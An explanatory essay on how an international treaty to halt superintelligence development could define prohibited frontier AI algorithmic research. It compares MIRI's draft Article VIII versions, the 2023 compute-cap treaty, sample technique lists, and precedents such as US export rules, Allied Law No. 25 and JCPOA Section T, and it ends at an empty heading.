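# Defining prohibited categories of frontier AI algorithmic research in a treaty

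## What frontier algorithmic research is and why a treaty might ban some of it

Frontier algorithmic research is work on the methods developers use to build and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers model design, the preparation of training data, the training procedure, and techniques that improve a model's performance after training. Better methods let a developer reach a given capability with less computation during training, so some proposals for an international halt to AI development would restrict some of this research as well as the size of training runs.

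The fullest such proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The research it regulates, called "restricted research", is divided into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research, which no party may do or allow. No such treaty is in force, and the drafters say the political will for one does not yet exist.

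### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Training sets these weights from examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training.

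The architecture is the plan of the network. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism identifies which parts of the input are relevant to which others. Developers then collect text and other material, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and cut what remains into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the long first pass over this data, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token. The optimiser is the rule that turns each error into a small change in the weights. With a better optimiser, the model reaches the same quality in fewer steps.

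A scaling recipe tells the developer how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. The arithmetic rests on an approximation that *UberWeb* (2026) gives as standard:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A well-known recipe from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows it for models from 113 million to 8 billion parameters. Under that recipe, training compute is about 120 times the square of the parameter count, so 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Developers often depart from it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. This uses training compute less efficiently, but a small model takes less compute to run.

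Post-training makes the resulting base model useful. Developers train it further on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct. Methods also affect how well the model performs when it is run, which is called inference. A "reasoning" model, for example, gets better results by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used during inference. A treaty clause that covered only pre-training research would miss much of the current progress.

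Day to day, this research can look modest. One task in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated AI research, is to minimize the computation used per training token while keeping a small language model's prediction error below a fixed limit. The model may have at most 50.3 million parameters and learns from a fixed pool of 631 million tokens. An experiment of that size takes minutes on a good chip. Finding out whether a trick that works there also works on a model a thousand times larger requires separate, expensive testing.

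### What 10²⁴ FLOP means in chips and days

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. People measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many it performs per second. Under the MIRI draft, runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal.

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Real training never reaches the peak; *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion, or 56% of it. At that speed, a single H100 would need almost 57 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the time for two clusters.

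| Training compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 13 days | 5 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | 130 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 years | 3 weeks |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 years | 7 months |

The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory and puts its price at roughly $500,000.

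These are good conditions, and actual projects take longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose main training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens, or just over 10²⁴ FLOP. Including crashes, that phase took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, about twice the chip time that the table implies. The larger *Apertus* (2025) model, at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, needs about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Newer chips are not always faster in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records pre-training at 21% of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, which is fewer operations per second than the H100s in *Deep Ignorance* delivered.

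None of this is at the frontier. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025.

### How a better method replaces compute

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and does nothing else. With existing methods, a run at the cap produces a model that scores 60 on a test of general ability. The parties consider a score of 80 dangerous, but reaching it would take 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap prevents it.

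Over the next few years, researchers publish a better optimiser that halves the compute needed, a data-filtering method that halves it again, and an architecture change that divides it by 2.5. If the savings multiply, the new methods together have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, meaning they match the old methods' results with a tenth of the compute. A developer can then train the dangerous model, the one that scores 80, with 10²⁴ FLOP, so it gets built without any run exceeding the cap.

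Small clusters also become more capable. The model that scores 60 used to take three and a half years to train on 16 H100s, so in practice nobody would have done it. It now takes 130 days. The parties therefore have to lower the cap and monitor smaller groups of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) predicted that its thresholds would fall over time for this reason.

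Something close to this exchange happens in practice, though less cleanly. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about a sixth as many tokens as the same-sized Qwen 3 32B, comes near it on a suite of reasoning tests. Their model is ahead on some mathematics tests and well behind on a test of graduate-level science. Much of the work went into choosing and preparing data. Better data also saves compute, so a clause restricting "algorithms" has to state whether it covers research on data.

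### MIRI's reasons for restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it on the premise that developers are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The case for a research ban depends on accepting that premise. They also offer three reasons why a limit on training would not be enough.

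The first is steady progress. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a later paper from the same institute, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. To hold capability constant, the minimum size of monitored clusters has to fall at the same rate. A minimum of 16 H100s, divided by three each year, would be a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

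Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer alone produced a 7.2-fold saving, close to two years of ordinary progress. If efficiency improved smoothly, the parties could lower the thresholds on a schedule and would foresee problems, but a jump might give them little warning.

The last reason for a ban is that an approach other than deep learning might succeed. Scher and colleagues mention approaches such as brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms, and expect them to need far less compute than deep learning. A treaty that relies on counting chips would then not catch them. This reason has the least evidence behind it, and Barnett calls the possibility "more speculative". It is also the hardest to draft for, because the treaty would have to cover fields that have not produced a frontier model and may never do so.

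A serious objection to banning research is that a cap on training might slow it without any further ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need large runs to find out which are useful. Preventing those runs should therefore stop some progress, though Scher acknowledges that how much is not publicly known. Based on the arithmetic alone, I think the length of the halt matters more than any individual reason for or against a ban. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a one-year pause requires lowering the training threshold only once, but lowering it repeatedly cannot sustain the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind. Barnett expects some research restrictions to be necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months.

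### The case against a research ban

Most public criticism in 2025 and 2026 has been aimed at proposals broader than a treaty clause on research. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation opposed a ban on superintelligence in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). In September 2026 the British government rejected a similar ban that more than 70 members of parliament and peers had requested (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Much of the rest of the criticism concerns the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States Congress that month. These objections also apply to a treaty, though some apply more than others.

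One objection to a ban is the loss of benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, and that the bill would give these up on the basis of predictions (ITIF, 2026). He adds that China would not stop because the United States did. This second point is strong against a national law but much weaker against a treaty that China has joined and complies with. The first point applies to a treaty as well, and MIRI's own researchers accept it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists slower benefits among the drawbacks of a halt. An exemption for application-specific research, meaning work on one stated task such as medical imaging, would preserve some of the benefits, but not what scientists would have gained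 from better general-purpose models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a more sympathetic critic, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one of several years. But he considers a permanent and unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad. He prefers a rule that lets developers proceed once they can demonstrate safety to an independent authority, which would still allow for discovery.

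A ban may also deter researchers from work it does not cover, because scientists who risk prison and cannot tell exactly what is banned will avoid anything close to it. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the Sanders bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that its loose definitions cover systems already in use.

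*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption algorithm as an academic project in the 1990s and found that US export rules required a licence to share it. Bernstein argued that the rules prevented him from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences, and a district court agreed that they restrained speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent. Even so, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and their view carries weight because they favour research classification. Courts would presume a scheme for classifying such research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

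A ban might also be hard to enforce. US Representative Sam Liccardo wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that "No amount of regulation will stop AI development." That is only an assertion, but Scher gives better grounds for doubt. About half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop (an H100-equivalent is hardware with the capacity of one H100), and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". AI systems that do research would be even harder to find than human researchers, since anyone can copy them.

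Scher answers that inspectors need not catch every experiment, because a secret discovery is most useful in a large training run. Large runs take place on monitored chips, where inspectors can check the code for unfamiliar methods. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties alone would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The answer is reasonable as long as dangerous training needs a large cluster, though it becomes weaker with each method that escapes the ban.

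### What a drafter has to produce

If a ban is to do what MIRI wants with drawbacks that Marcus or Castro might conceivably tolerate, its wording must cover the research that would defeat a cap on training and exclude the rest of machine learning. A definition is under-inclusive if it misses dangerous work and over-inclusive if it covers work the treaty means to allow, and it can easily be both.

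The definition must also be usable. A researcher has to know before starting whether a project is legal, and an inspector who sees only code, records and chips has to reach the same answer. For example, a student might find a way to train a 50-million-parameter model with a fifth less computation. The change might help a phone recognise speech, make frontier training cheaper, or stop working at larger sizes. The student does not know which, and an inspector could not tell from the code. Discussing proposals to review research plans in advance, Scher makes the general point that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

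Drafters can define the prohibited research in three ways. They can ban research on listed techniques. They can ban any research that would raise general capability, or cut the compute needed for it, by more than a stated amount. Or they can limit the compute that an experiment may use, whatever its subject.

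## The clauses drafted so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit on training compute and defined "algorithmic improvement", but did not ban any algorithmic research. In 2025, MIRI published two versions of a treaty article that restricts the research itself. The same project can be restricted under one version and allowed under the other.

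### The 2023 definition

Miotti defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance in AI "algorithms, methodologies, architectures, or techniques" that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI systems or improves AI capabilities. There is no minimum, so a 1% saving counts. A slightly better spam filter probably counts too, because the treaty's definition of AI includes any system that learns from data and improves.

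However, meeting the definition has no legal effect, because none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. The closest provision is in Article III, which gives "algorithmic progress" as a reason for the parties to meet every year and review the compute cap. The treaty separately bans developing human-level AI and superintelligence, but that ban applies to systems, so a researcher who makes training cheaper without building such a system does not violate the treaty.

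This approach avoids having to police research, but the cap has to keep falling. Governments can also do more at home, since Article XI lets each country regulate AI by criteria other than compute. The definition would be too broad if a later drafter copied it into a ban. Most machine learning papers report either better results or more efficient ways to get them, and the ban would cover nearly all of these papers.

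### The version published with the book

MIRI's first version accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *Article VIII* of the accompanying treaty restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" that would improve capabilities or efficiency
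- distributed or decentralised training methods, and training methods optimised for consumer hardware
- AI paradigms beyond machine learning
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The meaning of the first item depends on *Article II*, which defines "methods used to create frontier models". The definition lists architectures, optimisers, ways of cutting text into tokens, data curation, data generation, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. It also includes other training methods and allows for new ones. Because the list includes data curation and data generation, the restriction on algorithms extends to research on data.

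The definition leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting (writing better instructions for the model). If one team trains a model to work through problems in steps, and another gets the same improvement by rewording the model's instructions, the definition covers only the first team's method. Miotti, by contrast, gives new prompting techniques as an example of progress that could make the compute cap too high.

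The word "frontier" narrows the first item less than it appears to. Article II does not separately define a frontier model, and it describes the methods as those "used in AI development". Students and leading developers use many of the same optimisers, so an improvement to one of them seems to qualify no matter who makes it. Any gain in the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use" is enough.

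The next two items are even broader, because they apply whether or not the research would improve anything. Distributed training usually means splitting a training run across several machines, which both university groups and large companies do. The wording also covers a method that lets hospitals train a shared tumour detector without pooling their scans. "Paradigms beyond machine learning" would cover programs built from hand-written logical rules, an old branch of AI that few people today regard as a route to superintelligence.

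MIRI defines the banned research this broadly because Scher and colleagues worry that if an agreement banned only machine learning, researchers might develop new paradigms that technically escape its definitions. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) summarised the restriction as "you're not allowed to do AI research". He called this "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some research, and said that verifying the ban was one of the plan's weak points.

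The article is milder than that summary because it lets controlled research continue under monitoring, so it does not necessarily ban everything its wide definition covers. An international body could classify the hospital project as controlled and let it go ahead. But the article gives no criterion for separating controlled research from banned research, so a researcher can learn from it only that a project needs a ruling. Even the lenient outcome would put a large part of machine learning under international monitoring.

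### The November 2025 version

The rewritten Article VIII in the report by Scher and colleagues begins with a general test, under which the agreement restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The draft defines ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Application-specific research is exempt if it does not advance general capabilities toward that level.

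The list that follows now covers improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. It also covers distributed training that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed specifically to evade the compute thresholds. The list no longer has a separate item for other paradigms, but the general test still applies to them.

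The two items on chips did not change. Scher and colleagues include them because better chips would draw less electricity for the same performance, which would make a data centre easier to hide. They also want to prevent new ways of manufacturing chips that inspectors cannot track.

The table classifies each provision by the test it uses. A technique test depends on the method or subject of the research, an outcome test on its effect, and a compute test on how much computation it uses. A provision could also use a purpose test, which depends on what the researcher is trying to achieve.

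| Provision | Research covered | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Book, item 1 | Better frontier methods, with any gain in capability or efficiency | Technique and outcome |
| Book, item 2 | Distributed or decentralised training | Technique |
| Book, item 2 | Training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Technique and purpose |
| Book, item 3 | AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Technique |
| November, general test | Research that materially advances toward ASI or undermines verification | Outcome |
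| November, item (a) | Better training methods for general-purpose AI, with a significant or dramatic gain | Technique and outcome |
| November, item (b) | Distributed training that enables ASI development outside monitored facilities | Technique and outcome |
| November, item (b) | Training methods optimised to evade the compute thresholds | Technique, purpose and compute |
| Both, chip fabrication | Advances in making AI chips or components | Technique and outcome |
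| Both, chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | Technique and outcome |

Most of the provisions combine tests, usually the field of research and what the work would achieve. The main change in November was to require a larger achievement. The exemption for applications also depends on two tests, the focus of the research and its effect.

Compute appears in only one provision, as a limit that the researcher is trying to get around. Neither version exempts small experiments. Training a 50-million-parameter model on 630 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly fifty thousand times less than the level at which the November draft requires monitoring of a training run. The research could still be illegal even though the run would need no approval.

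### What the narrower wording gains and loses

The book version restricted the hospital project, but the new one probably permits it, because a shared tumour detector does not help anyone build superintelligence in secret. The new version probably also permits a hobbyist's method for training a small model on a gaming PC, and most work on hand-written rules. This is a considerable gain for researchers in these fields, who would no longer need an international body to classify their work before they could be sure it was legal.

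They lose a way to work out harder cases for themselves, because the draft does not define "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically", or give a number or example for any of them. Such vague words are common in law, and a regulator can give them meaning through a series of decisions. A regulator deciding whether a merger significantly reduces competition can study past mergers, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of which discoveries led toward one.

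The drafters explain that the agreement's opening commitment rules out activities that "materially advance toward ASI" because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That is a sensible reason to stop early, but it makes Article VIII harder to apply. The article requires a judgment about how far a given discovery moves the world toward that point, which nobody can make without knowing where the point is.

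The words "significantly" and "dramatically" cause a separate problem. The draft applies "significantly" to gains in capability and "dramatically" to savings in compute, so it appears to set a higher bar for savings. But a method that reduces the compute needed for training can usually produce a more capable model with the original amount of compute. A developer could describe a discovery as a saving that falls short of dramatic, while an inspector could describe it as a significant gain in capability, and both could be right. A single measure, such as the compute-equivalent gain, would remove this inconsistency, though the parties would still have to agree on a threshold and a way to test it.

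The article also leaves unclear how the general test relates to the list. It restricts "only" research that meets the test, but says restricted research "includes" the listed items. On one reading, everything on the list is restricted automatically. A chip design that used 2% less power would then be restricted, since the chip items have no minimum, while a new training method that saved far more might not be. On another reading, each listed item must also meet the general test, which would exempt the chip design but require a second judgement in every case. The word "includes" also suggests that research outside the list can be restricted if it meets the test.

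It has also become unclear whether research on data is prohibited. The November report keeps the old definition of "methods used to create frontier models", which includes data curation and data generation, but the new Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A better filter for web pages might count as a training method or as an input to training. Scher acknowledges in the June 2026 paper on verification that data improvements may be hard to define and classify, and suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. An inspector could check compliance with such limits more easily than interpret the word "significantly", but the limits apply to what goes into a training run and would not restrict research on data.

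The notes that accompany the November article add to the confusion. In them, Scher and colleagues describe a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", along with anything that might increase AIs' capabilities, including advances in inference algorithms. "Might" is much weaker than "would", and the description has no equivalent of "dramatically", so it fits the book version better than the article it is meant to explain. Elsewhere in the report, they say that the restrictions aim to be "as narrow as possible" but may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

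The main report and the article itself also differ on other paradigms. Under the main report, the restrictions "may eventually expand" to them if they seem likely to lead to ASI, while the article already includes them, subject to the general test. A researcher working on brain-inspired AI could therefore read the main report as permission to continue for now.

Barnett, who helped draft the November report, later summarised the plan as restricting research that increases "general-purpose AI capabilities" or advances distributed training. This summary omits qualifiers that make most of the difference between the new version and the old one, so the rule it describes is close to the old rule.

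### One optimiser under three texts

A hypothetical researcher develops a new optimiser for language models. It reaches the same quality as existing ones with 15% less training compute, and tests suggest that the saving holds at large scale. The compute-equivalent gain is about 1.18. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, this gain equals a little under eight weeks of ordinary progress.

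Under the 2023 treaty, the optimiser is clearly an algorithmic improvement, and the researcher may publish it. At the next annual review, the parties could respond by lowering the training cap from 10²⁴ to 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cancel the benefit to anyone training at the limit.

The book version restricts the work because Article II lists optimisers by name and the new optimiser makes AI development more efficient. The size of the efficiency gain doesn't matter. The researcher still cannot tell whether the project is controlled or banned.

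The November version most likely does not cover the project. Few people would call a 15% saving dramatic, or eight weeks of progress a material step toward a machine that could destroy humanity. On the other hand, 15% of a $100 million training run is $15 million, which a developer would certainly consider material, and the drafters' notes also favour restriction. A cautious university lawyer might advise the researcher to ask for a ruling first, in which case the narrower wording saves less trouble than it seems to.

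The problem is harder when several researchers make improvements of this size. Seven independent improvements, if their savings multiply, reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.1, slightly more than an average year of progress. Allowing all seven permits the gradual erosion that MIRI wanted a research ban to prevent, but if the regulator counts them together, the seventh researcher may be restricted for doing what the first did freely. The book version avoids this problem, which is the best argument for its breadth.

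The November draft has a second safeguard, which the book's Article VIII lacks. Training runs large enough to need monitoring may use only techniques on an approved-methods list. The researcher could lawfully invent the optimiser and use it in small runs, but nobody could use it in a monitored run until the agreement's technical body added it to the list. The list would not prevent its use in undeclared runs at a secret data centre.

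It also creates a conflict within the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that novel methods in a monitored run "would be evidence that restricted research had taken place". That inference would be wrong for this optimiser, because Article VIII probably allowed the research. The technical body could avoid false accusations by registering lawful improvements as they appear. If it also approved them for monitored runs, each approval would make the training that the agreement allows slightly more powerful.

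### Where the drafting stands

MIRI does not present either version as finished. In an online discussion of the November report, a reader asked what category could capture the dangerous research and still be politically acceptable. A drafter replied that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and expected to work on the question next.

Later publications have not settled where the boundary lies. In the June 2026 paper, Scher treats the choice of which research to restrict as out of scope and "remains agnostic" about the boundary. Scher also uses "restricted research" to mean only the banned part, which doesn't match the terms of the draft the paper builds on. When Scher and colleagues published their report in a conference proceedings in July 2026, they reprinted the main text and referred readers to the earlier full version for the treaty articles.

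A survey of verification methods can reasonably leave the boundary open, because many methods, such as whistleblower protection, would be useful under almost any definition. Others depend on the wording. Scher notes that software could enforce a ban on all new training by distinguishing training from inference, but that most realistic definitions would be harder to check from chip activity.

Where the paper has to assume a rule, the test is usually whether an algorithm is new. In one example, an automated code reviewer flags a program because it "implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". In another, inspectors check that every algorithm in a monitored run is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The 15% optimiser would fail both checks, whether or not its savings count as dramatic under Article VIII. Novelty is easier to check than progress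 toward superintelligence, because an inspector can compare the code with a record of existing methods. Someone would first have to compile that record and decide how different a method must be to count as new.

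## Defining the ban by a list of techniques

The most direct way to define banned research is to name the techniques. Researchers can then check a project against the list before starting it, and inspectors can check code against the same list, without having to predict what the work will lead to. The drafters have to decide how much research each entry covers, how precisely to describe each technique, and from what date a method counts as new.

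An entry on the list can name a field (neural-network training), a family of methods within it (optimisers for neural networks) or a single method (Muon, an optimiser from 2024). A ban on research into neural-network training would cover most people who work in machine learning, while a ban on research into Muon would leave them free to improve every other optimiser.

An entry on the list can identify a method by its name, a description of the calculation, or reference code. Developers can easily change a name, and small edits make code look different. A description of the calculation is harder to get around, but only an expert can apply it. A precise list of the most promising methods would also give violators a starting point. Drafters can only describe methods they know about, and companies keep some of theirs secret.

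The list also needs a cut-off date that exempts methods already known, or a ban on transformer research would cover work on models that people already use. A method could count as known if someone had published it by that date, or if someone had used it. Publication is easier to prove, but companies would lose the methods they had kept secret. A rule based on use would let them keep these methods, but they could lie about what they were doing before the treaty. If the drafters announce the date in advance, researchers have a reason to publish everything they can before then.

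### A sample annex

A treaty's annex on training methods might begin like this:

> No party may conduct or allow research on the methods below, except on versions published before 1 January 2027.
>
> 1. Architectures: attention mechanisms whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the input's length.
> 2. Training efficiency: optimisers for neural networks.
> 3. Scaling recipes: formulas for setting a model's parameter count and number of training tokens from a compute budget.
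> 4. Decentralised training: methods for training one neural network at two or more sites that exchange updates less than once per training step.

In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation. A more efficient version would help both frontier developers and biologists who analyse long DNA sequences, and the first entry would ban research on it for both groups. The entry would not cover research on state-space models, which process long inputs efficiently without attention. The drafters could extend it to any architecture that processes long inputs efficiently, but the ban would then be defined by a result instead of a technique.

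The second entry covers a whole family of techniques, so a student who modifies an optimiser for a handwriting-recognition exercise would break the treaty, but a developer could save as much compute without breaking it by choosing better starting weights or ordering the training data better. It is unclear whether the entry covers a new learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the weights change as training proceeds. Some researchers would call the schedule part of the optimiser, and others would call it a setting.

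Scaling recipes are hard to police because they leave little trace. The well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is a single number, and an inspector who reads the training code can see how many parameters and tokens a run uses but not how the developer chose them. The entry doesn't cover rules for dividing compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which may matter more now. A developer could also train a dozen small models of different shapes and copy the best one without writing down a formula. Yet the entry does cover a biologist working out how large a protein model a small grant can pay for.

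The fourth entry covers the hospitals' shared tumour detector, because such projects usually exchange updates infrequently. But the entry misses a method that exchanges updates at every step and compresses them a thousandfold, which could be just as useful to someone connecting several hidden sites.

Adding "for general-purpose AI models" to each entry would exempt the hospitals and the biologists from the ban. But the same code can often train both general-purpose and specialized models, so an inspector would have to find out which kind the researcher intended to train.

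### Lists that governments have written

The US Commerce Department, which controls sensitive technology exports, has written both very broad and very narrow descriptions of AI. In 2018, its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, which listed 14 categories of technology that might need export controls. The AI category had 11 entries, including "neural networks and deep learning", computer vision, natural language processing, and planning, with scheduling and game playing as examples of planning. A research ban based on this list would cover work on airline timetables and chess programs.

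But the notice did not impose controls on any of these fields. Officials evidently knew that a list of fields was only a starting point, since they asked the public for criteria to identify the specific technologies within them that mattered to national security. They also kept the existing export-control exemption for "fundamental research."

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) went to the other extreme. It required a licence to export one kind of program to any country except Canada. The program had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, to analyse aerial or satellite images and similar data. It also had to have all four of these features:

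- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle
- a step that evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation between the examples
- training of the network to detect the object
- use of the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns

A software company can tell in an afternoon whether its product fits this description, but it can escape the rule almost as quickly. A program whose users type commands instead of clicking on images lacks the first feature, and one that uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network lacks the third and fourth.

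The law firm Hogan Lovells observed in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) that the rule did not appear to come directly from the 2018 effort, so it would be wrong to treat the rule as the finished version of that effort. The listing was also temporary and would have lapsed after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended it. A narrow, temporary entry is reasonable for an export rule, where a loophole lets one product through, but a treaty against superintelligence needs to have far fewer loopholes.

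The broadest precedent for banning research itself comes from occupied Germany. In 1946 the Control Council, through which the four Allied powers governed the country, issued Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*. Schedule A listed nine subjects on which the law banned applied research. Schedule B listed nine more that required written permission from the military commander of the zone. MIRI's banned and controlled research correspond roughly to these two schedules, except that a scientist could tell from the German lists which subjects were banned and which required permission.

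The entries varied widely in scope. Schedule A included all of "ship construction and the behaviour of ships", applied nuclear physics and jet propulsion, while a further schedule of forbidden chemicals included single compounds such as nitroguanidine. Schedule B included ball bearings and synthetic rubber. The drafters divided research on radio waves by purpose, banning it for detecting objects, as radar does, but allowing it for television with permission.

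The law treated fundamental research more leniently. The Control Council defined such research as exploratory work aimed at discovering "new knowledge, theories, principles or laws of nature". If the work was not mainly military, the law banned it only where it needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. A physicist could therefore continue theoretical work, but not build a large machine that would be useful for such research.

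A similar rule for AI might let anyone study how small networks learn but bar them from using large clusters. However, machine learning has no comparable gap between theory and application. The finding that a model's error falls predictably as compute grows is fundamental research by the law's definition, yet a developer can turn it into a scaling recipe by fitting a curve. A new optimiser would probably count as applied research, since that definition includes improving a known industrial process.

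German laboratories did go through the procedure. *Research Establishments*, a CIA library record, describes a full set of applications and reports that laboratories in the American zone filed between 1946 and 1948, but it does not show how many scientists ignored the law. The Allies also had armies in the country and could inspect any laboratory they had authorised. The parties to an AI treaty would have nothing like that power over one another.

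### The dispute over Section T

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, or JCPOA, is a closer model, because Iran negotiated it and inspectors had to check compliance. Section T of its first annex, which the UN Security Council (2016) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of work that Iran agreed not to do because they could contribute to a nuclear bomb:

- designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
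- work on systems that detonate explosives at several points, if suitable for a bomb
- work on special cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, if suitable for developing a bomb
- work on neutron sources driven by explosives, or special materials for them

Each item is a single activity, much narrower than the German entries, but the second and third still depend on the word "suitable". Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, points out that oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems. The deal allowed the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's parties, to approve such equipment for monitored non-nuclear use.

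In 2017 the parties to the Iran nuclear deal disagreed about whether anyone could verify Section T, with Russia arguing that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no authority over it and Western powers arguing that it did. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" (Business Recorder, *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, 2017). Iran had promised declarations, safeguards or access for inspectors elsewhere in the deal, but Amano could find no such promise in Section T. He thought clearer definitions of the technology would help.

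Blanc thought the problem was exaggerated. The agency reportedly believed that its normal inspection powers covered 90% to 95% of the work, and it could demand access to other sites under a separate section. No case outside those powers had come up yet. Blanc also opposed a plan by the agency's technical managers to write detailed specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc argued that a specific list might "essentially license" Iran to use equipment just below the limits, so inspectors should investigate case by case.

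Amano and Blanc were partly talking about different problems. A treaty can state who may inspect and what records a laboratory must hand over without defining every technique. An AI treaty should include both rules in its text, since Section T shows that omitting a sentence about inspection can lead to a dispute over whether inspectors have any role. Blanc's warning about specifications is harder to address because it applies to any list precise enough for a researcher to rely on.

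The ban on computer models is the part of Section T most like a ban on AI research, because modelling may leave behind only software and papers. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian academic publications and examined 157 closely. They concluded that Iran was probably breaking the ban with weapons-related modelling presented as civilian or non-nuclear work. They also found new university departments taking part, possibly to spread the work out and make it harder to track.

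They inferred their conclusion from research with other possible uses, and they call the violations likely, not proven. This uncertainty is a bad sign for a drafter, because specialists could not say for certain whether the work was on the list even though the papers were public and the list was short.

### Ways around a list

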